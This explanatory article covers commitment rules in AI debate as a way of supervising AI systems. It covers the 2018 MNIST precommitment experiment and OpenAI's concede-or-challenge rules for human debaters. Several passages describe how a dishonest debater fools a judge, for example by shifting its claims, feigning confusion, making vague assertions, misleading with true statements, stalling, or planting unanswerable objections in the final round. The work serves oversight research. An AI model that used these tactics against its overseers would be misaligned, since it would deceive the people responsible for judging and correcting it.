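# Commitment rules in AI debate: whether binding debaters to their claims exposes deception

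## What commitment rules are and why AI debate might need them

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. A developer can take the verdict as the answer or use it as the reward signal for training the debaters. Commitment rules can be added to hold debaters to what they have said. One rule might require each debater to name its answer before the argument starts, and another might require it to either accept or contest every objection. The aim is to stop a debater with a wrong answer from changing its story each time a flaw is exposed.

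Developers commonly train AI systems by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and this goes wrong when people cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment, which readers who do not understand the science cannot grade. Debate is meant to address this problem by giving a second AI system with the same knowledge an incentive to point out what the first got wrong.

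### The basic protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a contest between two debaters. Both see a question and each states an answer. Their answers may be the same, since neither has to lie. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to find faults in the other's case.

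"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every destination, because the debate follows one line of objection and reply until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess and that neither side thinks it can overturn.

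All of this rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They support it mostly by analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick checks can, with one helper, confirm answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once supplied. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation runs.

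One of their examples shows how, and why commitment matters. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a million. Alice states a total and how many of those primes fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the bad part, and after about twenty splits they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. But the method works only if Alice can't revise her earlier counts. If she could change them after Bob had narrowed down the error, she could move it to another part of the range and Bob would have to start again.

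Irving and colleagues assume that in ordinary debates, a debater who switches arguments has admitted defeat. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. If Alice then replied "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska. They acknowledge that this rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk.

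But the basic protocol does little to enforce the assumption. It records each debater's answer and leaves the rest as free text, so the judge has to notice when an argument has changed. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran debates with human debaters at OpenAI in late 2019 and reported in *Writeup* that judges often could not do this. They assigned the correct answer to one debater, the "honest debater", and a wrong answer to the other, the "dishonest debater". The dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or kept repeating variations on their most persuasive point, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered.

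Debate has had some success without elaborate rules. In the experiments that Michael described in 2024, judges answered questions about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that they had not read, after reading a debate between two people who had. They did significantly better than judges who heard from a single adviser, randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The debaters could produce certified quotations from the story. Researchers at DeepMind used tasks with no text to quote and a weaker language model as judge, and got no positive result. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to quotations alone. Still, a certified quotation gives the judge something fixed to check a claim against, and when there is no shared text, a debater's own earlier words are one of the few fixed things the judge can use instead.

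### Commitments, beliefs and the public record

The vocabulary of commitment rules is older than AI debate. It comes from the study of argument, mainly from Charles Hamblin, a philosopher at the University of New South Wales who published *Fallacies* in 1970. Walton and Johnson (2011), in *Special Issue on Charles Hamblin*, explain a commitment in his sense as a proposition that someone has gone on record as accepting. In AI debate, a commitment is a statement that the rules hold a debater to for the rest of the debate. The commitment store is the public record of a participant's current commitments. It changes as the participants make their moves, and formal dialogue games specify exactly how.

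A commitment differs from a belief. Commitment rules bind a dishonest debater to its claim even when it knows the claim is false. This is much of their appeal, because a judge can read what a debater wrote but cannot see what it believes. Irving and colleagues consider giving each debater access to the other's activations, the internal numbers that a neural network computes as it works, and remark that intentional lies would then be trivial to discover "if not to refute". A debater that discovered a lie this way would still have to convince the judge, and would need the written record to do so.

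Walton and Johnson caution that philosophers have failed to agree on a precise distinction between commitment and belief, apparently because they cannot agree on what a belief is. A debate rule can mostly avoid this dispute because it depends only on what the debater put on record, though that is harder to establish when the wording is loose.

A debater can take on a commitment by asserting a claim or by making a concession, which means accepting an opponent's claim or objection. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, distinguishes the two by the obligations they create. A speaker who asserts a claim must defend it on request, while one who only concedes it doesn't have to, though the other side may then use it in further arguments. Retraction is the withdrawal of an earlier commitment, which some rules allow and others don't.

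Two other methods control when debaters make commitments. Under precommitment, a debater states an answer or argument before its opponent moves and cannot change it later. Cross-examination means questioning a debater about an earlier statement and showing the judge the answer. In the strict version that Barnes and colleagues designed, a copy of the debater from the time of the statement gives the answer, so it cannot tailor its reply to later events.

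### One debate, argued twice

Suppose a worn bearing caused a pump at a waterworks to fail one night, and a judge has to decide whether the cause was the bearing or a power surge. Both debaters have read the station's 300-page log. The judge has not, but can check any single line that a debater quotes.

In the first version of the debate, there is no commitment rule. The dishonest debater opens by claiming that the surge stopped the pump. The honest debater replies that, according to the log, the pump stopped at midnight and the surge came at two. The dishonest debater answers that "stopped" was shorthand, since the pump was barely turning when the surge came and the surge stopped it completely. The honest debater objects that the pump must then have had some other fault before the surge. In the fifth and last turn, the dishonest debater agrees and says the power supply had been unstable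 all week, which wore the pump down.

By now the dishonest debater has said first that a surge broke a working pump, then that the surge broke a pump that was already failing, and finally that a week of bad power caused the damage. Each change sounded like a clarification. The honest debater has responded to the first two explanations but has no turn left to address the third, and a judge who isn't keeping careful notes may remember only that the dishonest debater always had an answer.

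Commitment rules put each debater's explanation on a record that the judge can see. A debater must answer direct questions about a recorded claim, and refusing to answer counts as conceding the point. A debater may withdraw a claim, but any argument that relies on that claim is withdrawn too.

The dishonest debater opens as before, and "the surge stopped the pump" now goes on the record. In the second turn, the honest debater asks whether the pump was running when the surge hit. Answering "no" would contradict the record, and "that depends what you mean by running" would count as a concession, so the dishonest debater says yes. In the fourth turn, the honest debater quotes the log entry for midnight, which shows zero flow, and the judge checks the line. In the fifth turn, the dishonest debater has to concede that the pump had already stopped, and its explanation comes off the record. It can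 still bring up the week of unstable power, but the judge will see that it is replacing an explanation that failed.

The honest debater had the same evidence both times. The rule stopped the dishonest debater from reinterpreting its claim after seeing that evidence.

### Four questions to ask of a rule

Commitment rules can work very differently, so it helps to compare them by what they bind, when they take effect, who detects a breach, and what the penalty is.

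A commitment rule may bind a debater to only its final answer, to every claim it makes along the way, or even to the meaning of particular words. The scope matters because if the rule in the pump debate had bound the dishonest debater only to the answer "an electrical fault", the debater could have told all three of its stories without breaking it.

A claim can become binding before the opponent has spoken, when a debater makes it, or only once someone asks about it. The later it becomes binding, the more the debater knows about which version will survive. In the 2018 image experiment by Irving and colleagues, the liar did much better when it could leave its claim open until the end.

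Software, the opponent or the judge could detect when a debater breaks a commitment rule. Software is reliable but catches only superficial breaches. Kovařík and Carey (2019) point out in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that a designer can automatically forbid a debater to repeat the same string of text but needs a judge to catch the same point in other words. A reworded contradiction poses much the same problem. The opponent is better placed, since it understands the subject and gains from every breach it exposes. Michael suggests that judges should credit only debaters who argue in good faith under set "rules of engagement", which the opposing debater would help to enforce. The judge must still be able to tell whether a complaint is justified, because a dishonest debater can make false ones.

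The penalty for breaking a commitment can range from a mark on the record to loss of the whole debate. A dishonest debater will accept a trivial penalty and carry on, but if any breach loses the debate, an honest debater will lose after a single slip.

### Why consistency should favour the truth

The clearest early case for commitments in AI debate comes from Kovařík and Carey, who set out to model mathematically when debate leads to true answers. They imagine two debaters arguing over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, before a judge who can look at only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is a collar on an otherwise white cat. Each claim narrows what the speaker can say next, until one of them makes a losing claim. That claim may contradict the speaker's own answer or a commitment from an earlier argument, or it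 may be specific enough for the judge to check. For example, if one debater says a given pixel is white and the other says it is brown, the judge can settle the debate by looking at that pixel.

Kovařík and Carey call commitments and high-level claims "critical for the success of debate" because they expect consistency to favour whoever is describing the real world. The likely reasoning is that true statements about one picture cannot contradict each other, so an honest debater who knows the picture can answer each new question by looking at it. A dishonest debater has to invent answers that fit everything it has already said and everything the judge might check, and each answer further limits what it can say next.

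They also expect commitments to save time, and one of their examples suggests how much. Suppose a statement is true only if K separate facts all hold, and they do. In their basic model, a debater can argue only by revealing one fact at a time, so the honest debater needs K turns to prove the statement, while the dishonest debater only has to avoid helping. They call such questions unfair. With commitments, the honest debater can claim outright that all K facts hold, and the other side must concede this or name an exception. Any exception the dishonest debater names will be false, and the judge needs to check only that one, so the debate takes two statements and one check, however large K is.

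Kovařík and Carey present commitments as a direction for future work. They prove nothing about them, and that extension is not in their paper. Their theorems cover a simplified game in which debaters never make false statements, on the assumption that an opponent would point out any lie and the judge would test and penalise it. A theory of commitments would need a model of how commitments bear on one another, and what they call effect rules, which specify how each new argument changes a debater's commitments. So this is a plausible argument about incentives, and it depends on the dishonest debater having to say something definite.

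### Why binding rules might backfire

If training rewards winning and the rules penalize only contradictions, debaters may well learn to make vaguer claims, which are harder to contradict. In the pump debate, the dishonest debater made a mistake by saying that the surge stopped the pump. "Electrical problems played a part in the failure" would have been much harder to contradict. The honest debater, who says that the bearing seized at midnight, would then be the one with a precise claim to defend.

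Barnes and colleagues explain that a judge cannot simply rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because their honest debaters inevitably did so too when they had only 250 characters to make an argument about unfamiliar physics. Irving and colleagues suggest a rule that might help with honest uncertainty. When an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters could state how confident they are in each point, and an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. This would protect careful hedging, but it would do less about a sentence whose meaning changes depending on how it is challenged.

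Commitment rules can also discourage honest correction. An honest debater can misread a log or pick the wrong word, and if retracting a claim loses the debate, it has a reason to defend the mistake. Krabbe regards retraction as essential to reasonable discussion, because a dispute can end in agreement only if someone gives up a claim or a doubt. In his view, a person who never retracts anything, even in the face of cogent arguments, would "hardly qualify as a reasonable discussant". But he also recognizes that a discussion cannot progress if someone grants a premise, waits for the other side to build an argument on it and then takes it back.

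Irving and colleagues describe a variant of debate that reduces the pressure on debaters to defend their earlier mistakes. A separate agent makes each statement and earns its own reward, so the agent playing Alice in the seventh round has no motive to defend a lie or mistake by the agent that played Alice in the second. However, the judge then has to score individual statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than judging the debate as a whole.

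The worry about correction matters less the better the debaters are. Irving and colleagues justify the rule against switching arguments by looking at the end point of training, where both debaters already use the best arguments available. An honest debater at that point has nothing to take back, so strict rules don't hurt it. Before that point, debaters make mistakes, and a strict rule's value depends on how much more often it catches the dishonest debater in a contradiction than the honest one. If the dishonest debater avoids enough contradictions through vague wording, a strict rule could hurt the honest debater more. For the more permissive kinds of discussion, Krabbe advises allowing retraction but making it "just a bit costly", for instance by having a withdrawn reason take down the argument it supported. Under that rule, an honest debater can give up a minor error with little damage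 to its case, while a dishonest one that withdraws the claim its whole case rests on has little left to argue with.

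## Stating the answer in advance: the 2018 image experiment

The simplest commitment rule is precommitment, which requires debaters to state their answer in advance. Irving and colleagues tested this in their 2018 paper with a guessing game about images, and reported results with and without the rule. They chose images because the language models of the time were too weak to debate in words. The debaters had an advantage over the judge because they could see the picture and the judge could not.

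### How the game worked

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Both debaters saw the whole digit. The judge saw only four or six pixels, depending on the version of the game, and the debaters chose which ones. The honest debater argued for the true digit, and the dishonest debater tried to get the judge to prefer a wrong one.

Irving and colleagues trained two judges, both small neural networks, before any debate took place. One judge saw four pixels of each digit and the other saw six, chosen at random from those with ink on them. Each learned to name the digit by giving a score to each of the ten possibilities. The six-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time after 30,000 batches of 128 images, and the four-pixel judge reached 48.2% after 50,000. The researchers then froze both judges. Training them alongside the debaters would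 have required the true answers during the debates, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

At the start of a game, each debater named a digit. They took turns revealing one inked pixel at a time. The judge then compared its scores for the two named digits, and the higher score won. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest one could pick pixels that gave a false impression. In an example that Irving and colleagues published alongside the paper, the picture shows a 5 and the dishonest debater calls it a 6. It reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which a 6 would also have. The honest debater responds with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank, and the judge decides on 5.

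The debaters were search programs that did no learning of their own. They chose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a method used for games such as Go, which plays out many trial games and concentrates on the most promising moves. Before each move, the program ran 10,000 trials. Each trial ended with a full set of revealed pixels, which the program gave to the judge to find out who would win. The program then played the move it had tried most often. Because both debaters could test moves against the actual judge on the actual picture, they were much closer to ideal players than any debater arguing in words.

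### With and without the rule

In the version without precommitment, the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit. It won if any wrong digit got the highest of the judge's ten scores. This is equivalent to letting it name its digit after the last pixel is revealed, when it can pick whichever wrong digit has the highest score.

To model precommitment, Irving and colleagues played nine games on each picture, one for each possible lie. The dishonest debater won the picture if any of the nine lies succeeded. This let it choose the best available lie but not switch lies during a game. Because the search is partly random, taking the best of nine attempts favours the dishonest debater. The researchers averaged three runs for each lie to reduce the noise.

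The table gives their results. The last column subtracts the win rate without precommitment from the win rate with it.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest win rate, no precommitment | Honest win rate, precommitment | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% | 32.8 |
| 4 | Dishonest debater | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 18.3 |
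| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% | 25.5 |
| 6 | Honest debater | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 20.0 |
| 6 | Dishonest debater | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% | 8.9 |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% | 14.5 |

With four pixels, debate under precommitment raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. Without precommitment, the gain was less than a third as large. With six pixels, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% under precommitment, and the gain was about half as large without it. Without averaging over three runs, the figures with precommitment would have been 83.8% and 87.7%, so averaging explains only a small part of the difference between debate with and without precommitment.

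Precommitment made the most difference when the dishonest debater moved last. Without it, that debater can choose its final pixel and its digit together, after seeing all the earlier moves. At four pixels, the honest debater did 17.4 points better moving second than first when there was no precommitment, but only 2.9 points better when there was. Kovařík and Carey suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if swapping the order of play changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably far from reliably favouring the truth. By that standard, precommitment improved the game considerably.

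### Why a fixed lie is easier to refute

A smaller game shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose the picture shows a 4, and the only plausible wrong digits are 1, 7 and 9. Each debater reveals one pixel, and the dishonest debater goes last.

The honest debater has two useful pixels. One is on the left arm of the 4, where a 9 would also have ink but a 1 or a 7 would not. The other is at the right end of the crossbar, past the stem, where a 7 with a bar through it would also have ink but a 1 or a 9 would not. In this example, the judge rejects any digit that doesn't fit a revealed pixel, and if a wrong digit remains, the dishonest debater has a pixel that tips the judge towards it.

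| Honest debater's pixel | Is 1 still possible? | Is 7 still possible? | Is 9 still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm | No | No | Yes |
| End of the crossbar | No | Yes | No |

Without precommitment, the honest debater loses whichever pixel it reveals, because neither one can refute all three lies. If it reveals the left arm, the dishonest debater argues for 9, and if it reveals the crossbar, the dishonest debater argues for 7.

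With precommitment, the dishonest debater names its digit first, and the honest debater chooses its pixel in response. The honest debater shows the left arm for a claim of 7, the end of the crossbar for a claim of 9, and either one for a claim of 1. It now beats every lie, even though the picture, judge and pixels are the same as before.

With precommitment, the honest debater can use a different pixel to refute each lie, which is easier than finding one pixel that refutes them all. In a longer game, the honest debater needs a plan for responding to the opponent's moves instead of a single pixel. Without precommitment, the same plan must work whether the dishonest debater settles on 7 or 9. Irving and colleagues explain their results the same way, saying that declaring an argument in advance reduces the number of arguments the other side must be ready for.

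The rule doesn't stop a lie that the honest debater has no evidence against. If the crossbar in the picture stopped at the stem, the honest debater could not rule out a 9, and the dishonest debater could safely declare 9 at the start. In the real experiment, the lies that succeeded under precommitment were mostly 8s and 9s, and debaters found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were more scattered. Irving and colleagues suspect that the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9 because debaters could reveal only inked pixels. A good way to show that a digit isn't an 8 is to reveal a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the game didn't allow that. A dishonest debater can therefore get around precommitment by declaring a lie that the rules of evidence make hard to refute.

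### How far the result carries

Irving and colleagues called the experiment "quite preliminary", and later work is a reason for caution about its headline comparison. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a forum post, describes a similar game in which the judge sees four of a picture's 36 cells. With one random selection of cells, the judge named the right MNIST digit 60.6% of the time. Averaging the judge's scores over every possible selection of four cells raised this to 93.5% without any debaters. When perfect players debated before the same judge, the first debater named the right digit 95.3% of the time, only slightly more often.

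So a judge who sees one random sample of pixels is a weak baseline, and the 2018 rise from 59.4% to 88.9% probably overstates how much debate contributes. The estimated effect of precommitment doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing debates with and without precommitment before the same judge.

But that judge had learned from random pixels, and it treated the debaters' carefully chosen pixels as if they were random too. A judge who understands the game might discount a pixel that a debater had an obvious motive to reveal. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, some judges learned from debates and could also see which digits the debaters had named. The first debater always named its digit at the start. The second named its digit either immediately afterwards or only after all four cells were visible. The timing made almost no difference, with judge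 accuracy on MNIST at 94.0% and 94.1% when each debater had one turn. This isn't a clean test of the 2018 rule, because the second debater was free to agree with the first, but it suggests that the timing of a commitment may matter less when the judge is better informed.

Early commitment also caused a problem when debaters were free to agree. When the judge couldn't see the named digits, two debaters who committed at the start often chose the same one. Neither could then gain anything by revealing informative cells, and judge accuracy fell to 58.4%, compared with 87.8% when the second debater named its digit last. The post therefore recommends binding the first debater at the start and the second only at the end. This problem could not arise in the 2018 experiment, because one debater always had to argue for a wrong digit.

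Precommitment also did not disadvantage the honest debater in the 2018 experiment, since it could see the picture and knew the answer. On harder questions, an honest debater may not know what to declare. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it can show that the ignorance is justified. For example, a debater might claim that a game of Go will last too long to settle in a 100-move debate. The two sides could then play 100 moves, with one trying to finish quickly and the other to hold out. But if pleading ignorance wins too easily, debaters will do it whenever a question is difficult, and the debate will be useless.

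Two other features of the image game are harder to reproduce in words. First, a debater had to choose one of ten digits, so it couldn't declare "something with a loop in it" and decide later between 6, 8 and 9. Answers in ordinary language are often vague enough to allow this. Second, every pixel was genuine, whereas much of what the judge reads in a written debate is the debaters' own claims. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that a judge cannot always settle whether a debater has lied.

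Irving and colleagues took a step in this direction with a game for people that closely resembles Kovařík and Carey's dog-or-cat example. The two players can say anything about the hidden picture, true or false, but each may reveal one genuine pixel. The honest player usually won, although the games were informal and the researchers published no win rates. They usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to make up a detailed lie. A capable AI system might not need the extra time.

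Kovařík and Carey use a model to show that a debate can go wrong even with fixed answers and truthful evidence. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on. A judge who has seen all but one of the switches knows no more about the answer than at the start. Unless one debater has enough turns to reveal every switch by itself, the best strategy for both is to answer "fifty-fifty", which is wrong. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing a true fact that seems to refute the honest answer. The honest debater must then use a turn to reveal another fact that shows why it doesn't. Precommitment prevents neither problem, because the dishonest debater never needs to change its answer.

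No study of language-model debaters appears to have compared the same debates with and without precommitment. Researchers often assign each debater an answer to defend, so the commitment is part of the set-up. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) requires debaters to keep to a line of argument that fits their assigned true or false statement. This requirement has almost the opposite aim to the one in 2018. Developers have trained these models to be truthful, so without it both debaters might end up arguing for the same position in different words.

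The closest comparison is in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), where in some debates one model chose which answer to defend. It chose the correct one for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When it chose wrongly, a weak judge did much better after a debate than after hearing from that model alone. But this comparison varies who picks the answer, and doesn't show what would happen if a debater could change it halfway through.

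Precommitment may help less in language debates than in the image game, where it worked by letting the honest debater aim its evidence at a particular lie. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were almost as accurate (77%) when debaters could not see each other's arguments. Either the debaters weren't refuting each other effectively or the judge wasn't benefiting from their refutations. In both cases, knowing the opponent's answer in advance would be of limited use, though newer models may be better at using it.

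## Concede or challenge: the rules OpenAI tested with human debaters

A debater that has fixed its answer can still change its argument in many ways during a written debate. Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving worked on this problem at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 by running debates between people. They arrived at rules that required a debater to concede or challenge every objection its opponent raised.

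### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

The human debaters stood in for AI systems. Barnes and colleagues reasoned that if a procedure got correct answers out of human experts, it might also work for training AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

The OpenAI team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the debaters argue over whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.) The team wanted questions that debaters could reliably answer but attentive judges often could not. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos clearly showed what happens, but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation of why. The team also looked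 for the easiest questions on which debate should work but didn't, so the failures it found are weak evidence of how often debate fails in general.

The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. This target replaced a more conventional plan to show transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The baselines were judges' accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

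They dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. But the debates remained unreliable even with very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The team decided that honesty needed an obvious advantage, which would also be faster to check than a statistical difference. They then changed the rules each time a debate went wrong. There was no controlled comparison, and Barnes and colleagues report no success rates for either the free-text debates or the structured ones that followed.

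### How dishonest debaters escaped in free text

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked in up to 350 characters. One exchange about a floating iceberg shows how a dishonest debater could dodge a question by feigning confusion. The honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, then asked a new question about a different part of the problem. The honest debater had to explain the first question and answer the new one.

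A dishonest debater could also mislead using only true statements, by breaking the problem down in the wrong way so that those statements pointed to the wrong answer. The debate seemed to go worse when the honest debater spent its turns attacking this case than when it presented its own.

More careful judges might not have solved this. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes compared the judge to someone listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. Even a judge who reads closely may not be able to tell which alleged mistake to look into. The debaters do know, so Barnes wanted rules that would use their knowledge to direct the debate.

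### A round under the structured rules

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues settled on, one debater in each round defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. They begin by writing their arguments at the same time, using two to four supporting claims each. The statement under debate and its support must together fit into 250 characters, or about 40 words. Writing simultaneously removes any advantage from going first or last. It also makes both sides present a case, so the dishonest debater can't keep the honest one on the defensive throughout.

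Each debater then objects to the other's argument, again simultaneously and within 250 characters. Debaters can raise as many objections as the limit allows. An objection may dispute a particular claim or the way the claims fit together.

Next, each debater must concede or challenge every objection to its argument, so it can no longer reply by asking what "the density varying" means. Any objection it concedes becomes part of its argument. If it challenges an objection, it accepts that the whole debate may be decided on that point.

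One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. This recursion continues until the debate reaches a set maximum number of rounds (the depth limit) or no challenged objections remain. The judge then reads the transcript, focusing on the final round, and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

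The rules did not specify who should choose the objection for the next round. The team let the dishonest debater choose, as a harsh test, but this weakens the duty to answer. Suppose the honest debater raises two strong objections and a weak one. The dishonest debater can challenge all three and continue with the weak one, and no later round will examine the other two. The honest debater is therefore safest raising only objections it expects to win, which means leaving out some that are true but hard to prove.

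The rules leave another gap at the depth limit. Debaters can still raise objections in the last round, but neither side can concede or challenge them. A dishonest debater can save a plausible false objection for that round, and the judge will have to assess it without a reply.

### Counting primes

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a smaller version of the prime-counting debate, in which the debaters count the primes up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater says there are nine. The table shows the claim and objection in each round. In it, "between 5 and 10" means the numbers from 6 to 10.

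| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

The dishonest debater could support its total of nine by claiming that there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The count of four is correct, so the error must be in the count of five. The honest debater objects to that count, the dishonest debater challenges the objection, and the dispute moves to the numbers up to 10. The dishonest debater might now correctly claim three primes up to 5 but falsely claim two from 6 to 10. By the third round, the judge only has to check the five numbers from 6 to 10, and finds that 7 is the only prime.

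Conceding would not have helped the dishonest debater. If it had accepted in the first round that there are only four primes up to 10, its argument would have counted four primes in each half of the range, for a total of eight. That would have immediately contradicted its answer, so its only alternative was to defend a false claim about a smaller set of numbers.

A concession is so damaging here because the two halves must add up to the total. Claims in a physics argument are usually less tightly linked, so a debater might concede a point about the air bubble in an iceberg and keep its answer, perhaps by saying that the bubble wasn't essential to its case. The judge then has to work out how much the concession matters.

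### What the judge should infer from a concession

If a debate ends before the depth limit because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge has heard no argument about whether those objections were right. The team therefore told judges to assume that they would more likely than not have accepted each conceded objection after a debate, and that the remaining claims have no obvious flaws that they would probably have recognized as flaws. In effect, the judge relies on each debater to have raised the good objections and resisted the bad ones.

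Judges also assumed that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so they could accept anything both sides agreed on and rule against a debater if they found compelling evidence that it had lied or misled them. Looking for a lie is often easier than weighing two complete arguments. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption might be false, but argued that this wouldn't matter at the end of training. If an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, no matter how judges behave when both debaters lie.

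It may matter earlier in training, when neither debater is perfectly honest. A judge who can only tell complete honesty from dishonesty may not reliably reward a debater for lying less, which would leave the debater no way to improve gradually.

Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that the instructions about concessions were wrong. Debaters raise and concede objections to improve their chances of winning, which depend on more than whether an objection is valid. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has an incentive to raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. The honest debater should challenge the objection only if they are more likely to win that dispute than to win the debate after conceding.

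Suppose the dishonest debater raises a minor objection that the judge would accept only 20% of the time after a full debate. Raising it makes sense, because a 20% chance of winning is better than 10%. The honest debater would have an 80% chance if this objection decided the debate. If conceding the point leaves the honest debater with an 85% chance, it should concede. The judge will then assume that the objection was probably valid, but would have rejected it 80% of the time after a full debate.

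Silence can mislead the judge in the same way. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning and notices a flaw that the judge would accept as real 80% of the time. If the honest debater pointed it out, the dishonest debater would challenge the objection and could make the rest of the debate depend on it, raising their chance of winning from 10% to 20%. The honest debater therefore does better to say nothing, and the judge wrongly assumes that there was no such flaw.

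Better instructions for judges are difficult to write because debaters will adapt to them. If judges treat a concession as strong evidence against the debater who makes it, the honest debater's chance of winning after conceding the minor point might fall from 85% to 70%, and it should challenge the objection instead. Concessions then become rarer and mean something different, so the instructions need to change again.

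Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, formalize a version of the general problem. An uninformed decision-maker announces a rule for picking a winner, and two better-informed agents, who only want to win, choose their arguments in response. But they assume that the facts restrict which arguments each agent can make. OpenAI's dishonest debaters were free to assert things that weren't true, so a rule designed for Heckett and Conitzer's setting would not necessarily work in OpenAI's.

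### Paying for another round

By December 2020, the OpenAI researchers had revised the rules further. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a new way to choose where a debate goes next. Previously, a randomly picked debater chose, so a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question whenever its turn came, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could check. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about their winning, because a method that constantly produces draws is useless.

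The solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score if they want to decide where the debate continues. At the end of each round, both say whether they are willing to do this. If only one is willing, that debater decides. If both are, one is picked at random to decide, and if neither is, the debate ends.

Suppose a win is worth one point and a debater loses 0.05 points for each choice they make. An honest debater who needs four choices to reach a clear mistake loses 0.2 points but wins one, for a net gain of 0.8. A dishonest debater who makes four choices searching a sound argument also loses 0.2 points, but finds no mistake that would win the debate. The deduction therefore favours whichever debater knows where the other has made a mistake.

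The deduction for each step must be small enough for the honest debater to keep going. Irving and colleagues' search for an error among the primes below a million took about twenty steps. At 0.05 a step, the deductions would cancel the entire point that the honest debater stood to win. The honest debater also has to know which way to go at each step, so deductions don't help when neither side can locate the flaw.

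Deducting points for a challenge could also discourage some of the weak objections that made concessions hard to interpret. On the same scale, a challenge that raises a debater's chance of winning from 10% to 14% gains an average of 0.04 points, which is less than a deduction of 0.05, but one that raises it from 10% to 20% is still worth making. The judge could therefore treat a challenge made despite the deduction as slightly better evidence than one made without it, but a desperate debater would still have reason to pursue objections that will probably fail.

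### From claims to competing answers

The other changes in the 2020 update concern what debaters commit themselves to. In 2019, they argued over whether claims were true, which isn't always a clear question. Barnes gave Filan the philosophers' example "the king of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false when France has no king. Under the later rules, each debater breaks their case into smaller questions with answers, and the opponent can propose different answers. The judge decides which answer is better, so "probably" can beat a confident claim if the confidence is unjustified.

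Every round also includes a question about which main answer the smaller answers support. This question is meant to address arguments that mislead by implication. In the waterworks debate, a dishonest debater could say that there was a power surge during the night and that surges can stop pumps. Both statements are true, but neither shows that the surge stopped this pump, which had failed two hours earlier. The honest debater has no false answer to dispute, but it can continue the debate on what those answers imply. The 2019 rules already allowed objections to the structure of an argument, and the later rules included that issue in every round.

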